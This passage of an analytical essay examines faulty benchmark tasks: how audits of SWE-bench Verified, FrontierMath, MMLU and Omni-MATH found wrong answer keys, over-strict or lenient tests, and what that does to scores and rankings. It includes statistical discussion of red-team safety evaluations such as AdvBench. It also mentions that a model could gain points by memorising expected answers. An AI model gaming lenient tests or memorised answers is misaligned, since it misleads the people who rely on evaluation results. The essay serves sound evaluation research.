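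OpenAI tested this explanation by comparing scores within each time band, averaged over several scaffolds. If SWE-bench Verified merely contained more easy tasks, scores within each band would be the same as on the full set. They were about the same on SWE-bench Lite but higher on SWE-bench Verified, as expected if the check had removed impossible tasks from every band.

The test can't rule out that the check also favoured easier tasks within a band. About half of the 500 tasks are in the band from 15 minutes to an hour, so tasks in the same band can differ a lot in difficulty. An issue with a failing example and a suggested fix is easier than one whose missing details an engineer could work out from the code, even if both take half an hour to solve. Annotators would probably reject the second kind more often. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, because there are so few, and OpenAI ran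 each scaffold only once.

Comparing kept and rejected tasks on features that don't depend on the tests would help settle this. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison after selecting 381 of 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It found that the selected tasks were not easier, did not need smaller fixes and did not come mainly from a few projects. For a verified subset, fix size and source project would be useful to compare, but the share of tasks that models solve would not, because faulty tests lower that share among the rejected tasks.

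### What the 500 tasks contain

Brand and Denain found that Django, a web framework, supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks, while the five smallest of the 12 Python projects together supply about 8%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. By their figures, 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. The developers' fixes are short, averaging five changed lines for tasks under 15 minutes, 14 for those up to an hour and 50 for those between one and four hours.

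A high score therefore reflects skill at finding the right place in an existing Python project and making a small, well-described change. Scores also depend on the scaffold. GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. Brand and Denain concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own, although they warned that models had probably seen these projects in training. Leading models have since reached such scores, but these are little evidence of how well the models can design a new system or work in another language.

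Most of these limits also apply to the full set, which favours small, isolated bugs because it requires new tests. The later check added the preference for clearly written issues. Brand and Denain consider this a bias too, because engineers often have to work from vaguer requests.

### Unclear requests are part of the job

An engineer who receives a vague request has to infer what the person wants, look for hints in the code, or ask. A set with no vague requests tests very little of this. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, staff who tried the model on their own research tasks found that it excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked a human employee's broader understanding of goals.

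Vague requests are also common. Kim and colleagues examined 718 opening requests that developers typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the issue texts in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro were that sparse.

To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues cut their 381 tasks down to this level of detail and reworded them casually. They ran seven models three times on each version, and every model scored lower on the sparse one, by 6.4 points on average. In further tests with four of the models, omitting the desired behaviour from bug-fix tasks lowered scores by 8 points on average, while omitting the steps to reproduce the bug made no consistent difference. Casual wording had little effect.

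The ranking also changed slightly. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth to second place, half a point ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus. Kim and colleagues report a significant shift of 3.7 points between these two models, but the scores in their results table give a shift of only 1.5 points.

The main argument for removing vague tasks is that SWE-bench can't measure how well a model handles them. The model has nobody to ask, and the tests accept only what the original developers happened to choose, such as the exact wording of the scikit-learn warning. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) point out in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that a model that makes a lucky guess scores the same as one that would have asked. The sparse tasks in RealSWE have the same problem, because the tests stayed the same when details were removed from the text, so some of the 6.4-point drop may come from unfair grading.

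This argument is convincing for requirements that nobody could infer, but an engineer can fill many gaps by reading nearby code. In its 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI gave AI agents access to each project so they could tell which missing requirements could be inferred. The 2024 check kept issues with minor gaps, but its annotators often didn't know the project and probably discarded some fair tests of judgement along with the unfair ones.

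### Testing whether a model asks

A separate benchmark can test how a model seeks clarification by giving it someone to ask. A verified subset is a good starting point because its complete issue texts contain the answers. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and to simulate a user who could see the full issue and was told to answer only from it.

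Models rarely asked questions unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got with the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Only two models, both versions of Claude Sonnet, were good at telling complete issues from shortened ones. The shortened issues are not entirely realistic, since naturally vague ones contained more code snippets and error messages. Vijayvargiya and colleagues couldn't use the naturally vague issues because those have no verified complete versions for comparison.

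HiL-Bench makes the missing details harder to notice. Its annotators removed or obscured three to five necessary details in each of its 300 tasks, half of them in software and half in database queries. An agent usually discovers a gap only after it has started work. It can then ask a question, but it gets an answer only if the question concerns a registered gap. Four leading models from early 2026 solved between 67% and 85% of the software tasks within three attempts when they had all the details, but between 1% and 9% when they had to decide what to ask.

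That drop exaggerates how bad the models are at asking, because one missed gap is enough to fail a task. A model that finds each of four gaps with probability 0.35 will find all four only 1.5% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also report Ask-F1, which combines the share of gaps found (recall) with the share of questions that were relevant (precision):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

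The best software result was 41.1%. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Penalising needless questions is reasonable, since *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions can waste the user's time and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

Results also depend on how strongly the prompt encourages questions. In *LHAW* (2026), another test with details removed, the prompt warns that an automatic grader will check for exact answers and tells the agent to ask for any missing details. An agent that asks questions after such a prompt may not ask them in ordinary use.

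### Small groups and rare failures

Dropping most of a benchmark's tasks leaves few in each subgroup. A score on 45 tasks has a standard error of up to √(0.25/45), or 7.5 percentage points. SWE-bench Verified has only about 20 refactorings, so the standard error of a score on them can reach 11 points. Only three of its tasks are estimated to take more than four hours. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.4 solved none of these three and Mistral Large 3 solved one, although GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% overall and Mistral Large 3 scored 41.4%.

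Small sets are especially weak at ruling out rare failures, which matters for safety tests. If a model fails a share *p* of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Seeing no failures in 100 tasks is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

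DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 45 long tasks in Vals AI's test. Its true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 6.4% by the exact formula. It failed 4% of the short tasks, so the perfect result does not show that it is more reliable on long ones.

Medical researchers use the same formula to bound the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the formula also applies to subgroups, where *n* is smaller and the bound higher. Researchers also have to consider how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*. In a benchmark, thoroughness depends on the grader. If the grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

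*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests that try to make a model produce harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 harmful prompts, and a clean result on all of them gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. But a model that fails on one prompt in a thousand would still have a 59% chance of a clean result, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts. On a verified subset of 52 prompts, the same model would have a 95% chance of a clean result. Prompts written from the same template give even weaker evidence.

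A reported failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without knowing what the developer counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several developers' published results. An OpenAI result counts repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Neither count can simply replace *n* in the formula.

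The bound also covers only the kinds of request that remain in the set. Suppose a tenth of real requests are vague and the check has removed all vague tasks. If the model passes all 100 clear tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate for clear requests is 3%, but it might fail every vague one. Its overall failure rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 3% + 10%, or 12.7%.

### Stratified selection

Benchmark makers can preserve part of the original mix through stratified sampling. They sort the sound tasks into groups, such as time bands or projects, and draw a set number at random from each. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, recommends random or stratified sampling and found that only 17.1% used either.

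A selection of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, stratified by time, would always include four or five long ones. A purely random selection would include two or fewer about one time in seven. The leaderboard page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* says its subset was selected purely at random. Stratifying barely improves precision. For the model that solves 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, it lowers the standard error on 50 tasks from 6.1 to 5.7 percentage points.

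A subset doesn't have to keep the original proportions of its groups. Kaur describes a Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, with 300 questions in each of seven categories. Equal numbers give every category the same precision, and reweighting can restore the original proportions in the overall score. But the makers had already removed questions with highly sensitive keywords, and changing the group sizes can't make up for that.

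A subset can include every group but have too few tasks from some of them to measure performance on each. *REAgent* (2026), a paper on a coding agent, used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to save money and included tasks from every project. In a proportional sample of that size, the five smallest projects would have only one or two tasks each, too few for a useful score.

Stratified selection is also limited by the number of sound long tasks. With only 45 of them, a subset in SWE-bench's original proportions could have at most about 200 tasks, and the example model's score would have a standard error of 2.9 points. Keeping all 500 sound tasks and reweighting them is better, because it gives a standard error of 2.1 points. Checking the 595 tasks that OpenAI never reviewed would probably add only about 16 long ones at the same survival rate. Repairing some of the 330 or so rejected long tasks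 could add many more.

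## Do rankings change when faulty tasks are removed or repaired?

Removing or repairing faulty tasks usually raises every model's score. Rankings may stay the same if no model could pass the faulty tasks, but they may change if the old grading was random or favoured one model. Recent checks of medical questions, MMLU and two mathematics benchmarks show both outcomes.

### Faults that cost every model the same

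*From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, scored 12 models and then audited the answer keys of 612 questions. The four leading models disagreed on 445 of these, and all 12 models had missed another 107. The remaining 60 were a random sample of the questions that all 12 had solved. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, audited the keys, choosing its own answer before judging each key and without seeing how the other models had answered. A second reviewer then tried to defend each disputed key, which stayed flagged only if this reviewer also rejected it.

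The auditor flagged 136 questions, and 125 of the flags were upheld. Of those 125 questions, only 22 had a clearly wrong answer key, while 63 were ambiguous, 37 had a second answer that was just as defensible, and three had an outdated key. Removing all 125 raised every model's accuracy by two to three percentage points. The ranking stayed the same, except that DeepSeek V4 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro had tied at 86.83%, and Flash then moved slightly ahead, with 89.87% to Pro's 89.56%.

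This is weaker evidence for a stable order than it seems. All 12 models had missed the same 65 of the 125 questions, so only removing the other 60 could change the order. The audit also skipped most questions that separated only the weaker models, so it was a poor test of their order. Flash's new lead is also too small to mean much. If each model answered each question once, the published percentages imply a full set of roughly 1,900 to 3,700 questions, where a lead of 0.31 points is at most 11 questions and less than one standard error.

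A December 2026 preprint on MMLU shows the same limitation more clearly. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already resolved 34 of these. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six cases unresolved. The key was wrong in all 63 resolved cases, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

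One question asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because GDP counts only domestic production.

Correcting these keys cannot change the order of the 12 models, because each lost the same 61 points and would gain the same 1.1 percentage points. Only wrong keys on which the models gave different answers can affect the order, and a search for unanimous disagreement misses them. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the questions in the comparison, and EconoTimes reports that the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of them. Correcting the other 51 could change the gap between two models by up to 1.9 percentage points, if one model had matched every wrong key and the other had given every corrected answer.

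The kind of error affects which of these happens. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, describes errors including parsing mistakes, such as MMLU listing C when the original source gives B, and questions that lack necessary context. Nearly all good models will be marked wrong on a mislabelled question, but when context is missing they have to guess, and some will guess the listed answer.

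### FrontierMath before and after repair

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Tiers 1 to 3 form the base set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems. A model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and a program checks the result.

More than 60 mathematicians helped to develop the FrontierMath benchmark, and experts reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. At the launch, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. That estimate was far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and planned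 a thorough human review before releasing corrected scores.

Version 2 followed on 12 June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives these counts:

| | Version 1 | Repaired | Removed | Version 2 | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final share may be higher than the May figure of a third partly because the May figure covered only fatal errors. Version 2 is a corrected set, since Epoch AI repaired 92% of the faulty problems. Removing all the faulty problems would have left 203 problems instead of 338 and made the random error in a score about 29% larger.

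Scores on FrontierMath rose sharply from version 1 to version 2. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4 in version 1, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In version 2, it scored 82.5% and 58.5%, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results. Twelve of the benchmark's problems are public, and Epoch AI normally reports results on the rest.

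The change in scores is close to what would happen if every faulty problem had been impossible to pass. In that case, the rise from 50% to 82.5% would imply that 39% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 were impossible, and the Tier 4 scores would imply 35%. Both figures are slightly below the shares that Epoch AI repaired or removed, as we would expect if a few of the faults were harmless.

Two older models also have Tier 4 scores on both versions. GPT-5.2 scored 17% on version 1 at its highest reasoning setting, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32% on version 2, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page. The same page lists 20% for an OpenAI model from October 2025 that is probably GPT-5 Pro. That model solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, on version 1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It also solved six in a separate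 run through the ChatGPT website, but it solved eight different problems across the two runs, so part of its rise from 13% to 20% could be chance.

The three models keep their order on version 2, and GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over GPT-5 Pro grows from 25 points to about 39. The closest pair on version 1 was Gemini 3 Pro, at 19%, and GPT-5.2, which solved one problem fewer. Epoch AI's page has no version 2 score for Gemini 3 Pro, so the two can't be compared on that version.

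An earlier repair did affect some models more than others. Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for both problems, while GPT-5 Pro and two other settings of GPT-5.2 should have received credit for one. Each problem is worth 2.1 points, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2. A wrong answer key lowers a model's score only if the model can solve the problem, so stronger models tend to lose more points.

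Repairs could also change the rankings if one developer's models had learned the faulty answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems and solutions, while Epoch AI holds some back. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the Tier 1 to 3 problems that OpenAI could see and 42% on the held-out ones. On Tier 4, it scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on those held out. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, so there is little reason to think that faulty answers helped OpenAI's models.

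The repair matters more for conclusions about absolute ability than for rankings. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists an October 2025 analysis titled "Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models". At the time, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Since 42% of the problems later needed repair or removal, models may already have been close to the highest score possible on version 1. A Chinese news article, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reports that by September 2026 models had solved every Tier 4 problem in version 2 at least once.

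### The same answers under two graders

A clean set of tasks can still produce the wrong ranking if its grader makes mistakes. Omni-MATH contains 4,428 problems from mathematical olympiads, and its grader, Omni-Judge, is a small AI model that compares each answer with a reference answer. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version, Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice, and the team edited 647 of them (14.6%) to correct the formatting, restore missing information or add tags.

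The tags mark 247 problems that don't suit this kind of grading. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 54 ask for an estimate, 61 involve an image and 25 should be deleted, with some problems in more than one group. Excluding them leaves 4,181 problems. The revision combines repair and filtering, but the team did not systematically check the reference answers.

Ballon and colleagues did not compare scores before and after this revision. They collected five models' answers to the 4,181 remaining problems and graded each answer twice, once with Omni-Judge and once with GPT-5 mini, a smaller OpenAI model.

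| Model | Omni-Judge | Rank | GPT-5 mini | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 3 | 89.93% | 1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 1 | 86.87% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 2 | 84.53% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.45% | 4 | 82.95% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 5 | 79.29% | 5 |

Replacing Omni-Judge with GPT-5 mini moves Gemini from third place to first. The effect is largest on the hardest quarter of the problems, where the switch raises Gemini's score by 12.0 points and lowers Kimi's by 3.9.

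GPT-5 mini is probably a much more accurate grader than Omni-Judge. The two disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases. In 14, the problem or the reference answer was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the others, mostly because it failed to recognise equivalent expressions. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6. A reviewer who reads only the question and the answer key will miss such grading errors, which Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* treats as a separate category of fault. Its example is a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00".

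Most of these errors cancel out in GPT-5's overall score. The two graders' totals for GPT-5 differ by only about 44 answers, so Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted about 150 that it rejected. The disagreements over Gemini's answers did not cancel out. But the mathematicians checked only GPT-5's answers, so Gemini's first place depends on GPT-5 mini grading Gemini's answers just as reliably.

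A better grader can also make a faulty answer key more harmful. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many, including (9, 2), where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave the complete solution. GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference answer, while Omni-Judge accepted it for bad reasons. GPT-5 would therefore have lost this point if GPT-5 mini had replaced Omni-Judge and nobody had checked the key.

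The published scores also show how much the 247 tagged problems could affect the rankings. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, the smallest gap between adjacent models is GPT-5's 1.58-point lead over DeepSeek. DeepSeek would have to beat GPT-5 by 27 points on the tagged problems to reverse that lead on the full set. With Omni-Judge as the grader, GPT-5 leads Gemini by only 0.04 points, and Gemini would probably overtake it on the full set if it got two more of the tagged problems right than GPT-5.

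Some tagged problems could produce such an advantage, because a model that guessed could have gained a few points over one that correctly declined to answer. GPT-5's responses to 28 of the 61 image problems stated that necessary information was missing, and manual inspection confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

### Small differences near the top of the scale

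If a share *f* of tasks is impossible and a model fails a share *e* of the sound ones, its measured failure rate is *f* + (1 − *f*)*e*. If 5% of tasks are impossible, a model that fails 5% of the sound tasks has a measured failure rate of 9.75%, and one that fails 1% of them has a rate of 5.95%. The first model fails sound tasks five times as often as the second, but its measured failure rate is only about 1.6 times as high.

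The order is still correct in this example, and the gap shrinks only from 4.0 to 3.8 points. But faulty tasks now cause 84% of the better model's failures. If models can pass some of these tasks by luck, the ranking can depend on which model gets more lucky passes.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 50 of them faulty, and two models have true failure rates of 1% and 2% on the sound tasks. The better model leads by 9.5 tasks on average. By Wang's rule of thumb for the variance between two models, random error on the sound tasks would put the worse model ahead less than 1% of the time. This rises to about 6% if the grader passes or fails each model on the faulty tasks by a coin flip. For two models with true failure rates of 50% and 51%, the same faulty tasks raise the chance of a wrong order only from 27% to 28%.

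Bias is also a bigger problem near the top of the scale. A model that had memorised the expected answers to ten of the faulty tasks would be credited with ten extra tasks out of 1,000, enough to cancel a true lead of 9.5 tasks. A model in the middle of the scale is more likely to have rivals several points away, so the same gain is less likely to change its rank.

The medical audit supports the idea that faults make up a growing share of the remaining failures. Two reviewers rejected the answer keys for 65 (61%) of the 107 questions that all 12 models missed, compared with 13% of the questions on which the leading models disagreed. *From Small to Large* reports that at least eight models agreed on an answer other than the key for 94 of the 107 questions, and that the reviewers rejected the key for 59 of those.

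### Which models the comparisons could separate

An unchanged ranking is good evidence of robustness only if the set was large enough to reveal a change. The last column of the table gives the smallest gap that a paired comparison on each set would usually detect, calculated with the same formula as before and typical variances.

| Case | Models | What changed | Change in scores | Change in order | Detectable gap |
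|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 12 | Filtered: 125 questions removed | Up 2 to 3 points | One tie broken | 1.4 to 2.0 points |
| MMLU, unanimous disputes | 12 | Keys corrected, 5,406 questions kept | Up 1.1 points | Impossible by design | About 1.1 points at a score of 90% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 3 | Mostly repaired: 48 private problems became 41 | Up 7 to 21 points | None | About 20 points |
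| Omni-MATH-2 | 5 | Grader replaced on 4,181 problems | From 0.1 down to 6.5 up | Third place became first | 1.6 points |

FrontierMath Tier 4 can separate GPT-5.4 Pro from GPT-5.2, but not GPT-5.2 from GPT-5 Pro. Of the 41 private problems in version 2, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 24, GPT-5.2 solved 13 and GPT-5 Pro solved eight. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 would be significant at the 5% level in McNemar's test as long as GPT-5.2 solved no more than seven problems that GPT-5.4 Pro missed. GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 Pro would not be significant even if GPT-5.2 solved every problem that GPT-5 Pro did, because the p-value would still be 0.06.

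The repaired set is also too small to establish which of two newer models is better. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Tier 4 scores of 88% for Claude Fable 5 and about 75% for GPT-5.5, a difference of roughly five problems. The repair did make those scores possible, since neither model could have come near 88% if more than a third of the problems had remained impossible.

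The medical and FrontierMath results suggest that when models are far apart, their ranking is probably robust and checking matters mainly for absolute scores. The evidence is much weaker for close competitors, because the medical audit removed many questions that could not affect the order, and FrontierMath's surviving order includes a pair of models it cannot separate. Of these cases, only Omni-MATH-2 had both thousands of tasks and a fault that affected models very differently, and its leader changed. Under Omni-Judge, Kimi led Gemini by 3.6 points, more than twice the detectable gap, so the lead would have passed a significance test even though Kimi was the wrong winner.

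Someone choosing between two close models can use task-by-task results to check whether removing the faulty tasks would reverse their order. They would subtract the number of faulty tasks that only the other model passed from the number that only the leader passed. The order reverses only if this difference is larger than the leader's total lead in tasks.

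## How many faults does manual checking miss?

Comparing two models without the faulty tasks requires knowing which tasks are faulty, and even a careful manual check misses some. The residual error rate is the share of tasks in the checked subset that are still faulty. Estimates for SWE-bench Verified range from 5% to 23%, and these mostly leave out tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions.

### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

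In February 2026, 18 months after the release, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. It chose the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, compared with three in 2024, and another team checked every problem they reported. OpenAI found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of these (35.5% of the 138), the tests require an implementation detail that the issue text doesn't state. Another 26 (18.8%) have tests for functions that the issue text doesn't mention, and the remaining seven (5.1%) have other faults.

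Pylint task 4551 is an example of an unstated detail. Pylint checks Python code and includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user reported that pyreverse ignores type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds, and asked to see the types in the diagram. The developers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name, but the issue text doesn't contain that name. A model can make pyreverse show the types correctly and still fail, because the test file stops with an import error before any test runs.

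The tests for SymPy task 18199 check functionality that the task's text doesn't mention. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, which finds the numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue text reports one bug, which is that the function omits the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The developers fixed this bug in a pull request that also resolved two other issues and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

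### From 138 tasks to all 500

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. The 59.4% rate cannot be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only tasks that had given a strong model trouble, and tests that reject correct solutions are a common cause of such trouble.

The percentage depends on the model as much as on the tasks. o3 had trouble with the 82 faulty tasks and with 56 of the other 418. On the same 500 tasks, a weaker model that had trouble with the 82 and with half of the 418 would have led to an audit of 291 tasks, 28% of them faulty. If a model had solved every sound task, all the audited tasks would have been faulty.

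Brand and Denain had estimated in June 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, examined 40 of them by hand and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the 500 would be faulty. They reached 10% by also applying the rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved. This implies a total of about 140 tasks, almost as many as in OpenAI's pool, so the two estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's engineers rejected a larger share of the tasks they read.

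A more lenient standard at Epoch AI probably doesn't explain the difference, because Brand and Denain judged strictly to get an upper bound. For example, they rejected one task because its issue text mentioned negative hours while its tests also covered negative minutes. Chance alone doesn't explain it either, since 14 out of 40 has a 95% interval of 22% to 50%, which is above Epoch AI's estimate of 5% to 10%. The number of readers probably mattered more, because each of the six or more engineers could notice a fault the others had missed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still quotes its estimate.

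Some evidence suggests that unfair tests rarely affect results. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, maintainers reviewed 31 AI-written fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. But a task can have unfair tests even if the fixes that failed them were also wrong. The maintainers were also strict, approving only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had merged.

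A model can sometimes pass a faulty task by guessing what the tests require, inferring it from the surrounding code or remembering it from training. If no model could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 solved 485 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's evaluation, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks, including those that models usually solve. They gave the issue text and the tests to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked each whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks (23%). In one of these, the fix must stop a date field from crashing when someone submits a very large year, but the test accepts only the result "0-0-0", which isn't mentioned in the issue.

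Aggarwal and Hu measured this method's accuracy on tasks that earlier evidence had already classified. The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Adjusting for both kinds of error lowers the estimate only slightly, from 23.4% to 22.5%. The adjustment may be unreliable, because the already classified tasks were clear cases and many of the 500 are not. Among the 500, the two models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved.

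They also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests flagged as too strict, then reran 2,186 solutions that had failed, and 61% passed. Because loosening any test makes it easier to pass, they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. The difference is evidence that the flagged tests were too strict, although a solution that passes a looser test may still be wrong.

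| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Tasks examined | How they were chosen | Faulty | Implied share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 | Five leading submissions all failed | 14 | 5% to 10% |
| OpenAI | 138 | o3 did not solve them consistently | 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500 | Whole set | 117 | 23% |

These figures give a rough idea of how many faults the 2024 annotators missed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 44% of the 1,699 reviewed tasks were faulty, or about 750. About 540 tasks passed the check. If 16% of those were faulty, the check missed about 90 of the 750 faulty tasks, or 12%. Three independent annotators would miss that share if each caught about half of the faults. If 23% of the tasks that passed were faulty, the check missed about 17% of the faulty tasks, and each annotator caught about 45%. The starting figure of 44% is invented, but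 it doesn't affect the answer much. If 16% of the tasks that passed were faulty, any starting figure between 30% and 60% implies that each annotator caught between 44% and 56% of the faults.

### Wrong solutions that pass

An audit of failed tasks is a poor way to find graders that accept wrong answers. If a task's tests are too lenient, models usually pass it whether or not they have solved the problem, so it rarely appears among the failures. One cause of leniency is that SWE-bench runs only the test files that developers changed along with their fix. As *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out, a solution that breaks something outside those tests can still pass.

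Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for lenient tests by writing stronger ones. They used GPT-5 to add tests for code that the existing tests didn't reach. They then had it write plausible but wrong solutions that still passed, and more tests to reject them. They reran 11,041 solutions from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these solutions (19.8%) and at least one solution on 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

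These results may overstate the problem. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand, found those for 53 tasks too strict, and corrected them, but some doubtful tests may remain. In their main example, a Django issue asks for a database password to be passed to another program through an environment variable. Twenty-five solutions fail the new test because they don't convert a numeric password to text first. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an auditor looking for unstated requirements might reject the new test.

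The two kinds of error partly cancel in an average score. Aggarwal and Hu calculate that looser tests would add at most 33 to 60 solved tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, while Yu and colleagues' stronger tests removed an average of about 73. But the looser tests changed the ranks of 28 of the 30 submissions, and the stronger tests changed the ranks of all 30.

A random sample of tasks includes some that models pass, so it can reveal both kinds of fault. In February 2026, an independent audit of 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro found lenient tests more often than any other fault. One task required letting users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an address.

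The company Datacurve found the opposite balance in 30 random tasks from the same benchmark. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, as judged by an AI model. Datacurve has a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had an interest in the result. The two audits also counted different things, since a task is lenient if its tests ignore part of the requirements, even when every solution submitted so far meets them.

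### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

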